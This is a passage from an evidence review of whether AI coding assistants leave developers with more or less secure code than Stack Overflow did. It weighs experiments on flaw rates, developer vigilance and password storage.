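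Eight percent is a very low catch rate, but it is not clearly lower than the rates for forum code. Developers had corrected 12% of the vulnerable copies that Verdi and colleagues found on GitHub, and Acar's experiment suggested a rate between zero and a quarter. Even if all 39 judgements behind the 8% were independent, which they weren't, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 21%.

Knowing about security didn't seem to help much. Four of the ten people in each group worked in cybersecurity. Among the developers with an AI tool, none of the eight specialists used a secure key, compared with two of the 12 others. With the completion tool, only one of four specialists avoided command injection, compared with four of the six others. With the code-generation tool, the specialists did slightly better than the others, as two of four avoided it compared with one of six. These groups are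 too small to show that expertise makes no difference. Most of the specialists already knew about the security problems, but said they had concentrated on getting the program to work in the limited time.

One specialist using the completion tool started with a secure cipher mode. His program then produced an unrelated error. While he was fixing it, the tool suggested the weak mode, and he accepted it without question. His code would have been more secure if he had ignored the tool.

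The developer who avoided the tool for the address task explained that if she had gone straight to it, "I'd end up thinking its suggested code was the only way to go". She had noticed this on the SQL task, where she used the tool before thinking about the problem herself and ended up with its insecure query. This is only one person's account, but it fits the argument about a single answer. In a later experiment with manipulated ChatGPT answers, Serafini and colleagues also found that developers often trusted insecure suggestions.

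### What the people without a tool copied

The group without a tool did far better on three of the four flaws in the table. But the AI tools offered insecure code by design, while the web often offered secure examples, so the result may not mean that developers are more careful with code from the web.

For the encryption task, four of the ten people without a tool started from the same web page, whose example used a random key and a secure mode. Two others chose the same mode, which they said the official documentation recommended. On the address task, eight of the ten used a Python function that is safe against command injection unless the programmer changes a setting. They didn't think about the setting and left it alone, so they avoided the flaw without catching it.

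The web group's low figure for weak cipher modes, 11%, is therefore little evidence that its developers were careful. Oh and colleagues did not record what share of the web code was insecure, so the figure could reflect safe examples, careful developers or both.

SQL is the most informative task because searching the web did not lead people to a safe solution. Nine of ten people wrote vulnerable code without a tool, and nine of ten did so with the code-generation tool. Most participants used SQL regularly at work and felt more confident about this task than the others. The researchers credit only one person in the web group with a secure query, and that developer wrote it by accident, saying, "I just modified the code several times to remove errors".

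This suggests that the code people found explains much of the difference on the other tasks. It doesn't prove that they were equally vigilant with both sources. When nine out of ten people fail in one group, there is little room for the other to do worse, and a moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups of ten. Still, anyone who cites the 80% and 11% as evidence of carelessness with AI also has to explain why the rate was 90% in both groups on this task.

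Oh and colleagues also surveyed 238 people, mostly students, and the results suggest that what developers say about trust is a poor guide to what they do. Only 12% said they often trusted code-generation tools, and 37% said they rarely or never did. Just three people gave security as a reason for distrusting AI tools. The survey also asked people to find the vulnerable lines in two pieces of insecure code. In the first, 41% found the badly handled key, and in the second, 18% found the encryption flaw. Only 8% found both. Many of these people would probably have missed the flaws wherever the code came from.

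### Spotting ChatGPT's mistakes

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* is the closest to a direct test of how well people notice errors in answers from the two sources. The study used eight Stack Overflow questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly using GPT-3.5, the model behind its free version in 2023. For each question, participants saw ChatGPT's answer and a human answer in random order, in the same format and without labels. They rated how correct each answer was. They could run the code and search the web, but could not look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. The 12 participants, 11 of them students, had 20 minutes and got through about five questions each.

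The participants failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. Asked why, seven of the 12 said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions had convinced them. Six mentioned their own lack of expertise, although the researchers found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missing the errors. Two said they had trusted ChatGPT because it sounded human.

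These explanations are good evidence that fluency can hide a mistake. But the 39% figure doesn't show that mistakes are harder to spot in ChatGPT's answers than in a forum's, because the paper gives no separate figure for errors in human answers. That comparison would also have needed a set of incorrect human answers. Overall, participants rated the human answers higher for correctness, at an average of 4.4 out of 5 against 3.2 for ChatGPT's, and preferred the human answer 65% of the time. When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, however, it was wrong in 77% of cases.

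Even with the labels removed, participants correctly guessed which answer came from ChatGPT 81% of the time, often from its formal style and length. They may have been more wary of an answer once they suspected that a machine had written it.

In ordinary use, developers would probably miss more than 39% of such errors. The experiment asked people to check the answers, and few developers check so deliberately at work. It also put a second answer beside ChatGPT's, and four of the 12 said comparing the two helped them judge. Someone using only an assistant doesn't have a second answer unless they look for one.

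Security flaws are also harder to notice than most of the errors in this study. Many of ChatGPT's mistakes came from misunderstanding the question, using the wrong function, or getting the logic wrong, and a person who runs the code has a fair chance of noticing these mistakes. But running an insecure SQL query with ordinary input doesn't expose the flaw, which may be why participants here spotted 61% of incorrect answers while the professionals in Oh's study caught at most 8% of insecure suggestions.

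Studies at the time disagreed about how often ChatGPT's answers were wrong. In a larger sample of 517 answers, Kabir's team found incorrect information in 52%. *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI for Software Q&A?* (2023) found factual errors in 27% of ChatGPT's answers and 2% of human ones. *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023) found no fundamentally wrong answers from either source, and its authors preferred ChatGPT's on 97 of 130 questions. The studies used different questions and standards, but at least in the first two, readers of ChatGPT had many more errors to catch than readers of the forum.

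No one appears to have repeated the 12-person experiment with a newer model. The researchers tried GPT-4 on 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and it answered six correctly. Models have improved greatly since then, so anyone repeating the study today would have to look much harder for wrong answers. Participants would probably find those errors more difficult to spot, and after years of mostly correct answers, they might be less inclined to check.

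## The case that the source makes little difference

According to the second answer, developers usually check that code works and seldom look for security flaws, so they miss about as many in AI code as they did in forum code. The shop's joined query, for example, would pass this check whether it came from Stack Overflow or an AI assistant, because it finds Maria's lamp orders correctly.

The source can make little difference even if developers trust one more than the other. A developer who suspects that an assistant's code calls functions that don't exist may test it thoroughly, but only to see whether it works.

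### Working code as a sign of secure code

Most of the 27 professionals interviewed by Klemmer and colleagues said they mistrusted AI suggestions, and almost all said they read the code before using it. But most cared more about whether it worked than whether it was secure, and one didn't check security at all. Many ran the code and fixed whatever failed. About half also relied on colleagues to review it, and some said AI code went through the same reviews and tests as human code. One participant compared using it to copying from Stack Overflow, since in both cases the developer is responsible for making sure the code works.

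Klemmer and colleagues conclude that participants used the general quality of an assistant's code as a proxy for its security. The proxy has some basis, because careless code is often insecure too, but it misses security flaws that have no effect in normal use. One participant said he used AI only for a few lines at a time, and that such small functions "don't have security concerns at all". But joining user input into a SQL query can create a vulnerability in a single line.

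Participants reported careful checking and few security problems, but earlier experiments had found that users of AI tools produced plenty of insecure code. Klemmer and colleagues doubt these self-reports and suspect that professionals overestimate how well they can judge the security of AI code.

### Forty-four professionals, with and without Copilot

The experiment by Mousavi and colleagues provides some of the best evidence for this view. For each Java task, 22 of the 44 freelance professionals used Copilot and the other 22 did not. Everyone could use the web, so the experiment compared Copilot plus the web with the web alone. This is closer to a comparison with forums than a test against unaided coding would be.

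One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to complete a program that counts the unread messages in a user's Gmail inbox. The program used OAuth, which lets people give a program access to an account without sharing their password.

| | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Connection task: working solutions | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Connection task: average time | 26 minutes | 14 minutes |
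| OAuth task: working solutions | 10 of 22 (45%) | 20 of 22 (91%) |
| OAuth task: average time | 62 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Fully secure solutions, both tasks | 0 | 0 |
| Said their connection code was insecure | 3 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Said their OAuth code was insecure | 5 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Copilot helped a lot in getting the OAuth program to work, but it had no significant effect on security. A solution counted as "fully secure" only if it avoided every flaw on the researchers' list, so the results for individual flaws are more informative.

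On the connection task, nobody in either group checked the server's hostname. A program can confirm that a certificate is genuine and still fail to confirm that it belongs to the right server. An attacker with a valid certificate for their own website can then pose as the bank's. Nineteen people without Copilot and 18 with it also used an outdated version of the encryption protocol or didn't specify a version. (Mousavi and colleagues counted the second as a flaw because the default might be insecure.)

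Only three participants, two without Copilot and one with it, turned off certificate checking completely, the flaw that dominated the study of Android apps by Fischer and colleagues. But Mousavi's team had already set up each computer to trust the server's certificate, so participants never saw the error message that leads people to look for this quick fix. The low numbers therefore don't show that participants were more careful.

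Every OAuth program the researchers analysed lacked two random codes that protect the login, one against forged requests and the other against interception. Two people without Copilot also sent data over an unencrypted connection, which nobody with Copilot did.

A count of flaws in finished code usually combines the supply rate and the catch rate, but the missing hostname check is an exception. If all 44 programs have the flaw, nobody in either group caught it, whatever the web or Copilot had offered them. With 22 people in each group, the true catch rates could still be as high as about 13%. Like the SQL result in Oh's experiment, this result can't rule out a difference for flaws that are easier to notice.

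Participants knew that the researchers would evaluate security, yet only seven mentioned it in their prompts to Copilot. Five of those had simply copied the wording of the task. The other two raised it deliberately:

- One got his OAuth program working and then asked Copilot to review it "from a security perspective". Copilot recommended encrypted storage for login credentials, among other things. He stopped there and changed nothing.
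- The other told Copilot to act as a security expert. Its first answer accepted any certificate, with a note to replace that part before real use. He asked it to double-check, and it restored the proper certificate check.

Lack of time does not convincingly explain this. Participants had two hours, and the average times add up to 76 minutes for those who used Copilot on the connection task and 49 minutes for those who used it on the OAuth task. Their pay was fixed, though, so they had little reason to keep working once a program ran.

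The researchers later reopened 38 of the Copilot conversations and asked it to improve the code "based on security best practices". Copilot corrected the protocol version in 13 of 14 cases and added the missing hostname check in 42% of cases. Many participants could therefore have fixed a serious flaw by typing one more sentence. The same request helped much less with the OAuth programs, where Copilot never mentioned the missing random codes. A developer who asked for a security review and got a list of improvements might well have concluded that nothing else was wrong.

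This view fits less well with the number of people who admitted that their code was insecure. Across the two tasks, eight people did so without Copilot and three with it. Similarly, in the experiment by Perry and colleagues, people with an assistant were more likely to think their code was secure. But a gap as large as eight to three would appear by chance about one time in five, and Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect.

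An assistant can also do more harm without making each program less secure, because it helps people finish more insecure programs. Copilot doubled the number of working OAuth programs from 10 to 20, and all 20 were insecure. Some of the people who failed without it would have given up or asked for help, and their flaws would never have reached users.

### Three groups build the same website

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment with a more ordinary task. In it, 159 developers completed a small Python website where users register, log in and keep a list of links. The researchers asked all of them to pay attention to security. One group could not use AI, another used the free version of Google's Gemini, and the third used the paid version. Participants could consult anything else they liked, and 84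 said they had used Stack Overflow.

They then gave each working program a score from 0 to 5, with one point for each of five flaws that it avoided. Two of these were SQL injection and insecure password storage, which means keeping passwords in a form that a thief could read or easily work out. The other three were:

- **Cross-site scripting:** an attacker enters code where the site expects ordinary text, and it runs in another user's browser.
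- **Cross-site request forgery:** a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request that the user didn't intend, such as deleting their links.
- **Improper input validation:** the site accepts input without checking that it is suitable, for example text that isn't a web address.

The 138 working programs had these flaws:

| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
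| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Improper input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| **Average score out of 5** | **1.81** | **2.07** | **2.26** |

The overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Almost everyone left the site open to request forgery, which fits the idea that the source is unimportant. Only four participants said they had taken any measures against it.

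The results for SQL injection fit less well with the claim that developers seldom look for security flaws. Even without AI, 79% of participants avoided it, while nine of the ten people without a tool in the experiment by Oh and colleagues did not. Nineteen of Jost's participants said they deliberately guarded against it. Developers evidently do look for some flaws they know about, at least after being asked to think about security.

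Password storage is the clearest sign of a difference between the groups. Programs written with Gemini had this flaw less than half as often, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. But the study compared five flaws, which gave it five chances to find such a gap, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Gemini may have supplied better code for passwords, or reminded people that passwords need protection. However, one participant said that its first answers stored passwords as plain text. He caught the problem, but Jost and colleagues had only the finished code and the survey answers, so they couldn't count how often participants caught flaws like this.

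More experienced programmers wrote more secure code. According to the main results table, about five extra years of experience raised the odds of avoiding a flaw by 23%, although the text also gives 43%. The correlation between experience and score was weak (0.2) but statistically significant, whereas the difference between working with and without Gemini was not significant. Several experienced participants said they used their own knowledge to check Gemini's answers.

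The groups were also similarly confident in their work. On a seven-point scale, they rated its security at 5.2 without AI, 5.4 with free Gemini and 5.5 with paid Gemini. If the assistant had made developers much more complacent, the gap should have been larger, especially as the code was no worse.

The experiment could make the groups look more alike than they were, because participants worked remotely and the researchers couldn't check whether those in the group without AI had used it anyway. They excluded seven people who admitted doing so. Of the 47 whose programs they analysed, 34 said they would have liked help from an AI, and some may have used one without admitting it.

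### How much a null result can rule out

Jost and colleagues calculated in advance that 159 participants would give them an 80% chance of detecting what statisticians call a medium effect. Given how much their scores varied, that is a gap of roughly 0.6 flaws per program between the best and worst groups. They analysed only 138 programs, so their chance of detecting a gap that size was somewhat below 80%, and they would often have missed a smaller one.

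The range of differences that fit the data is more useful than a verdict of "not significant". Using the published averages and spreads, a standard calculation gives these 95% ranges:

- People with free Gemini avoided somewhere between 0.2 fewer and 0.7 more flaws per program than people without AI.
- People with paid Gemini avoided somewhere between none and 0.9 more.

These ranges suggest that Gemini is unlikely to have made the finished code much worse, but a worthwhile improvement remains quite possible. The experiment is therefore good evidence against serious harm on this task, but much weaker evidence that the tool made no difference.

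An older experiment, *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022), tested directly whether an AI assistant makes code less secure. It gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C. Half had an assistant that ran on an early OpenAI model, and both groups could use Google and Stack Overflow. The researchers used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data can rule out a difference larger than a chosen limit. They set the limit at 10% and concluded that the students with AI produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others.

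That rate was per line of code. The students with AI also wrote about 13% more code on average, so they could have produced up to a quarter more bugs in total without exceeding the 10% threshold. Sandoval and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold was a judgement, and a bank might choose a stricter one.

The researchers also traced where the bugs in the AI group came from. About 63% were in code the students had written themselves, and 36% were in suggestions they had accepted. One student submitted a suggested function that turned a shopping-list item into text. It passed the basic tests, but a long enough item name would run past the end of the space reserved for it and overwrite other data in memory. The size limit was written near the top of the same file. The student had apparently checked only that the function worked, as this view predicts.

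### When engineers think about security

Bappy and colleagues argue that AI tools have moved security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. An engineer who writes a database query by hand may think of SQL injection while choosing how to build it. One who asks an AI for the query describes what it should do and leaves the security check until afterwards, when time is short and the code already works.

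Some of the 14 engineers who left security out of their first prompts had described specific vulnerabilities and good practice only minutes before. Bappy and colleagues call this the "prompting gap". They blame the design of the tools more than the engineers, because a box for describing what the code should do leads people to write about functionality. Engineers who had started work before AI tools were common did no better in the session than those who had always had them, but with 14 people in three groups, only a very large difference would have been visible.

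If this account is right, AI could make developers less vigilant than they are when writing code by hand, but not necessarily less vigilant than when they use a forum. Someone who copies a query from Stack Overflow also skips the writing stage, so any thought they give to security comes when they read a stranger's code. Developers who worked this way had moved from preventing flaws to catching them long before AI assistants existed.

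The evidence for a change over time also comes mainly from what engineers said about their own habits, because the study had no group working without AI. Participants disagreed about whether the tools had made them less aware of security. They may also behave differently at work than they did in the session. One said he was satisfied with the AI's output for the purposes of the research, but wouldn't be in his job.

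### Equal results from unequal care

Most of these experiments don't rule out the possibility that AI makes developers less vigilant, because the researchers counted flaws in finished programs. If the AI's suggestions are safer to begin with, developers can read them less carefully without ending up with more flaws.

The invented forum from earlier left 36 insecure snippets out of 100 after adoption. An assistant that supplied 40 would also leave 36 if its users caught only 10% of them, half the forum users' rate.

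Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, may have seen something like this. Their 25 participants, mostly students, each wrote one C program with Copilot and one without. One task was a sign-in function and the other, which proved harder, processed a file of transactions. The researchers told participants to write secure code and scored each solution from 0 to 100 by how many of the possible flaws it avoided.

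On the harder task, the average score was 57 with Copilot and 50 without. On the easier one it was 77 with Copilot and 81 without. Neither difference was significant. Participants edited 17% of the Copilot suggestions they accepted on the harder task and 22% on the easier one. Asare and colleagues suggest that people struggling with the harder problem wanted any solution that worked and paid less attention to security, while the quality of Copilot's suggestions didn't fall in the same way. If so, Copilot's suggestions made up for the reduced attention. The gap in editing is small, though, and people edit code for many reasons besides security.

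The reply can't explain the missing hostname checks in Mousavi's experiment, because nobody in either group caught that flaw. It is much more plausible for password storage in Jost's experiment, where Gemini could have improved the code without making anyone read it more closely.

Jost's figures are further, slight evidence of this. Among people with no security experience, the average score was 1.80 without AI and 2.68 with paid Gemini. Among those with security experience, it was 1.81 without AI and 2.00 with paid Gemini. The experienced group gained less, although they knew what to look for and should have gained more if the improvement had come from closer reading. This suggests that the others did better by accepting more of what Gemini gave them. However, these subgroups had only 19 to 31 people each, and the researchers couldn't see anyone's prompts.

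## The case that assistants leave developers with safer code than forums did

If a developer asks an assistant for the shop's order search and gets a prepared statement, the query is safe even when the developer never reads it and has never heard of SQL injection. The third answer is that this happens often enough to outweigh any loss of vigilance.

Assistants wouldn't have to supply much less insecure code than forums to leave developers with safer code, because forum users seem to have caught so little of it. If 45% of forum snippets are insecure, as in Chen's Java study, and users catch roughly 12% of those, as in Verdi's C++ study, about 40 of every 100 snippets would still be insecure after adoption. An assistant whose code was insecure just under 40% of the time would do better than that even if its users caught nothing. If they caught 8%, as in the experiment by Oh and colleagues,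 the assistant would about match the forum with 43% insecure code. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether assistants supply insecure code less often.

### The same Java questions, two sources

Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024), in *Just another copy and paste?*, compared the two sources directly. They sent GPT-3.5 Stack Overflow questions from Chen's Java collection and asked for code that would compile, without mentioning security. Then they ran CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, on the code from both sources. CodeQL needed code that compiled, which ruled out most of the forum snippets, and the final comparison had 108 snippets from each source.

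| | Stack Overflow | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets with at least one flaw | 83 (77%) | 87 (81%) |
| Flaws in total | 302 | 248 |
| Types of flaw | 22 | 19 |
| Weak or risky cryptography | 122 | 95 |
| Passwords or keys written into the code | 20 | 36 |
| Badly seeded random numbers | 16 | 0 |

ChatGPT produced 18% fewer flaws than Stack Overflow in this study, though the usual summary says 20%. ChatGPT's supply rate, the share of snippets with at least one flaw, was slightly higher (81% against 77%), but the difference was not significant. A developer who copied one of these snippets at random was about equally likely to copy a flaw from either source.

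Even the difference in totals is doubtful. The test that found it significant (p = 0.02) assumes that flaws are independent, but they come in clusters, and one forum snippet had 24. When Hamer and colleagues compared the snippets in pairs, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.25). They also used CodeQL rules that cover code quality as well as security, so the totals include some harmless faults, such as code that never runs.

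Only about a quarter of the 274 distinct flaws appeared in code from both the forum and ChatGPT. A developer who switched from the forum to ChatGPT would have seen less weak cryptography but more passwords written into the code. Someone who had learned from experience which flaws to look for in forum answers might have had to learn to spot different ones.

The forum answers dated from 2008 to 2017, so ChatGPT could draw on several more years of security advice. That doesn't make the comparison unfair, because a developer searching the forum in 2023 would still have found the old answers. But the comparison gives little evidence of how ChatGPT compared with recent forum answers.

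### Encryption code, with and without the word "secure"

In *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2024) read 400 Stack Overflow posts about encrypting data in Java. They found that 82% broke at least one of their 13 security rules, in either the question or the accepted answer. The rules were strict, banning CBC mode even though it is acceptable for some purposes, and counting keys that were obviously just examples as violations. Leaving out both lowers the figure to 45%.

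They then gave 100 of the questions to GPT-3.5 in three stages:

1. When they pasted in the question as posted and asked for a code example, three answers were free of violations.
2. When they asked for a "secure" example, 42 were.
3. When they went through the remaining answers and asked about the security of each insecure line, ChatGPT fixed another 26.

All 100 posts already contained a violation, so the three clean answers show how often ChatGPT reproduced flaws in the code it received, not whether it was safer than the forum in general. It corrected five violations and introduced four new ones.

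The jump from 3 to 42 is better evidence for the third answer. An old forum thread doesn't change when a reader wants secure code, but an assistant's answer can improve, and here one extra word was enough. The gain from the third stage is less useful in practice, because a developer who can point to the insecure line has more or less caught the flaw already. Firouzi and Ghafari tried telling ChatGPT to check every line itself, and that didn't help. ChatGPT also recommended a suitable encryption mode for a chat program, then an unsuitable one when they asked the same question later.

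So for a developer without specialist knowledge, the relevant figure is at most 42 out of 100, and it applies only if they ask, which few of Perry's or Mousavi's participants did.

### Newer models, longer answers

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but Lee, Ju and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Human vs AI*. They used 113 Stack Overflow questions about C, all posted after the models' training data ended, so that no model could have memorised the answers. The human answers were the first versions of the accepted answers. Each model answered every question three times.

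They counted calls to functions that are dangerous if used carelessly. One is `strcpy`, which copies text without checking that it fits into the space reserved for it. Three static analysers then judged which of the calls were unsafe. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the published counts:

| | Stack Overflow | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky calls per answer | 0.50 | 2.71 | 2.39 | 1.92 |
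| Share of those calls judged unsafe | 54% | 34% | 42% | 44% |
| Unsafe calls per answer | 0.27 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Unsafe calls per 1,000 lines | about 10 | about 11 | about 10 | about 12 |

Depending on the row of the table, the AI code is safer than the forum's, much less safe, or about the same. The models used risky functions more carefully than people did, but much more often. Their answers also ran to roughly 70 to 95 lines, compared with 27 for the forum answers.

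Some of that extra length comes from the instructions, which asked the models for a complete program. A forum answer might be a few lines to add to an existing program, and the developer has to write the rest, possibly with unsafe calls of their own. Unsafe calls per line therefore seem the fairest measure, and neither side has an advantage on it. The forum figures are rough, though, because the answers contained only 57 risky calls.

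A much larger comparison is less favourable to AI. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, collected 787,562 functions from open-source projects and gave each one's written description to three AI models, which produced their own versions. They scanned all the code with Semgrep, another static analyser. These are the shares of functions with at least one security warning:

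| | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

All three models did worse than people in Python and Java, even though the models' functions were only about half as long and so had fewer places for a flaw. In C the overall rates were closer. The AI code in C had 15% to 56% fewer of the most serious warnings, mainly because it had fewer buffer overflows, the type of flaw in the shopping-list function from Sandoval's experiment.

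These models were not the newest either, so Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 difficult tasks. They chose tasks on which at least two of the earlier models had shown the same type of problem, and Claude showed it too on 63% of them. Semgrep found a possible flaw in 30% of Claude's functions and 23% of the human ones, with the clearest gap in Python (28% against 15.5%). Choosing tasks that AI models had got wrong probably makes AI code look worse next to human code than it would on ordinary tasks.

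The study also didn't use forum code. People have usually tested and revised the code in an open-source project, but someone may have typed a forum answer in five minutes. AI code could be less secure than project code but more secure than what developers used to copy from Stack Overflow.

In *Secure Coding with AI*, Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025) examined code from developers' real conversations with ChatGPT. They confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 of 2,315 C, C++ and C# snippets, or about 2%. This rate is lower than the 5% of C++ forum answers in which Verdi and colleagues found flaws, but the studies used different methods. Verdi's team read every snippet, while Belozerov and colleagues used scanners to decide which files to examine by hand, so their total could omit flaws that the scanners missed. Their sample was also limited to conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

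The measurements up to 2026 therefore don't establish that assistants supply insecure code less often than forums by default. The only direct comparisons found about the same share of flawed snippets in Java and about the same number of unsafe calls per line in C. But neither comparison has enough data to rule out a difference of a few percentage points. If forum users caught as few flaws as they seem to have, a difference that small in assistants' favor would be enough to leave developers with safer code.

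### Storing passwords before and after ChatGPT

Supply rates don't measure what developers do with the code. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison of that is a series of experiments on password storage. Alena Naiakshina and colleagues began the series in 2017, and Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated two of the experiments in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, after ChatGPT had become popular.

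A website should store a hash of each password instead of the plaintext the user typed. A hash is the result of a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. When someone logs in, the site repeats the calculation and compares the results. The site should also add a salt, a random value that differs for each user. Without a salt, two people with the same password have the same hash, and a thief can look up the hashes of common passwords in a ready-made table. The calculation should also be slow, so guessing millions of passwords takes a long time.

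In the 2017 experiment, 20 computer science students had to finish the registration page for a university social network. The researchers asked half of them to store the passwords securely. The other half all stored them in plaintext. Freelance developers in a 2019 experiment were also much less likely to protect the passwords when they weren't asked to.

In a 2018 experiment with 40 students, everyone who copied code from the web submitted a secure solution. The copied code was more secure than what many of the others wrote themselves. But someone who searches for code to hash a password already knows that passwords need hashing, so copying can't be the only reason these solutions were secure.

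Yardim's team gave the same kind of Java task to 21 students in 2023 and 80 freelancers in 2024. They randomly assigned people to four groups, who received no extra instruction, an instruction to use an AI assistant, an instruction to store the password securely, or both. Everyone could use any source on the internet, including AI. The researchers scored each program from 0 to 7:

- one point for hashing the password and one for adding a salt
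- one point for a hash of at least 160 bits
- up to one point for repeating the calculation enough times to slow down guessing
- one point for a method that needs a lot of memory, which makes large-scale guessing more expensive
- one point for a random salt and one for a salt of at least 32 bits

A program that uses bcrypt, a popular password-hashing method, normally gets 6 points, which the researchers treat as the industry standard. Plaintext gets 0. These were the freelancers' results when they first submitted their code:

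| Instruction | Average score | Scored at least 6 | Said they used an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Use an AI | 0.3 | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Store the password securely | 4.0 | 10 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Both | 3.3 | 9 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The security instruction made a large, statistically significant difference, but the instruction to use an AI did not. Both groups told to use an AI scored slightly lower than the corresponding groups that weren't. None of the 20 people told only to use an AI reached the industry standard, compared with four of the 20 given no instructions. A gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten, so it is weak evidence that AI made the results worse. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers can get secure code simply by using an assistant.

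Of the 40 participants who received a security instruction, 31 said they would have stored the password securely without it. But only six of the 40 who received no such instruction protected it at all in their first submission. When the researchers asked people who had submitted plaintext to fix it, the average score in the group with no initial instruction rose from 1.3 to 5.2. In the group told only to use AI, it rose to 3.4.

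### Did the AI users do better?

Yardim and colleagues conclude that assistants helped when developers also had a security instruction. In the group that received both instructions, people who used an AI averaged 4.6 on their first submission, significantly higher than the 0.9 average for those who didn't.

But the researchers had asked everyone in that group to use an AI, so the seven people who didn't had either ignored the instruction or missed it. Six of the seven also stored the password without proper protection. People who skip one instruction may well skip another. They may also have been in more of a hurry or worse at understanding English. Any of these would lower their scores for reasons unrelated to AI.

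The groups that were free to choose are more informative:

| Instruction | Average with AI | Average without AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Use an AI | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Store the password securely | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Both | 4.6 | 0.9 |

AI users scored slightly higher than non-users among people given only a security instruction, and slightly lower among people given no instruction. The gap was large only where people who didn't use an AI had disregarded the task description. Even where people could choose freely, AI users may have differed from the others in experience or confidence, so these averages can't isolate the effect of the tool.

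The comparison with the years before ChatGPT has a similar problem. The freelancers in 2024 scored higher than those in the 2019 experiment, with or without a security instruction, and the researchers take this as a sign that AI helped. But 13 of the 20 people given no security instruction used no AI, and they wrote three of the group's four secure first submissions. Something other than AI must explain at least part of the improvement. The 2019 team recruited on Freelancer.com and the 2024 team on Upwork, so the two sites may have attracted different kinds of developers. Good advice on password storage may also have become more familiar in those five years.

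The students hardly improved. In 2017, three of the ten who used the same web framework protected the passwords, with an average score of 4.5. In 2023, seven of 21 did, with an average score of 4.6. In both experiments, about half the students had received a security instruction.

The 2023 students, however, show how an assistant can make up for missing knowledge. Seven of the ten told to use an AI got the registration page working, compared with one of the other 11. Two students who had known nothing about salts submitted salted hashes because ChatGPT's code included them. They didn't catch a flaw, and possibly couldn't have, but they scored 5.5 and 6. This fits Asare and colleagues' suggestion that Copilot helps most on harder problems, although the difference in their experiment was not significant.

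Other students received secure code and made it worse. ChatGPT suggested bcrypt to one of them, who had trouble adding the library to the project. The student told ChatGPT that adding libraries was impossible and asked how else to hash a password. ChatGPT offered unsalted SHA-256, a fast general-purpose hash, and the student, who used it, scored 2. Counting flaws in first answers would have missed this one, because the assistant's first answer was good.

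The strongest support for the view that assistants leave developers with safer code is still the experiment by Jost and colleagues, in which Gemini users stored passwords more safely. It is the strongest because the researchers, not the participants, decided who could use AI. But everyone in that experiment was given a security instruction, which is when assistants seem to help. In Yardim's experiment, most people without such an instruction did not protect the password, with or without AI.

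### Warnings that nobody asked for

An assistant could make up for this by pointing out security problems unprompted. A developer might paste in some code, ask why it crashes, and learn that it also has a security hole. On Stack Overflow, the developer would get that warning only if someone who read the question chose to comment.

*Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) describes a test of whether three models would warn about insecure code in 300 Stack Overflow questions. According to a summary by Belozerov and colleagues, none of the models (Claude 3, GPT-4 and Llama 3) warned consistently unless the question asked about security. When they did warn, their explanations were surprisingly detailed.

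This shows that the models often gave no security warning, but it doesn't show that forum users gave warnings more often. The researchers chose some of the questions because someone on the forum had already mentioned the security problem, so the forum was bound to succeed on those. Forums look worse in Chen's study of Java answers, where 25 of 32 matching insecure answers carried no warning.

Much of the insecure code in a conversation comes from the developer, so failing to point out its flaws matters. Belozerov's team found 56 vulnerabilities, 25 of them in code that the user had supplied. Firouzi and Ghafari also found that ChatGPT copied flaws from the questions into its answers.

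Newer models are much better at finding flaws on request. In October 2024, GPT-4o found 18 of the 32 vulnerabilities that Belozerov's team had confirmed by then. In September 2025, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each found between 44 and 46 of 56. Every file in the test contained a flaw, so these figures don't show how often the models would raise false alarms. The models were also explicitly asked to look for security problems, and a model that can find a flaw when asked won't necessarily mention it while fixing a crash.

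A developer may also fail to act on a warning. One of Yardim's students asked ChatGPT about checking passwords and got several suggestions for making the feature work, including a recommendation to use bcrypt. The student adopted every suggestion except bcrypt and later said in the interview that security had not crossed their mind.

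## Whether developers fail to look or fail to recognise the flaw

The student who ignored ChatGPT's advice about bcrypt had the right answer on the screen but wasn't thinking about security. Another developer might check every line for flaws and still approve an obsolete method because they don't know it is obsolete. A reminder about security would probably help the student but not the other developer.

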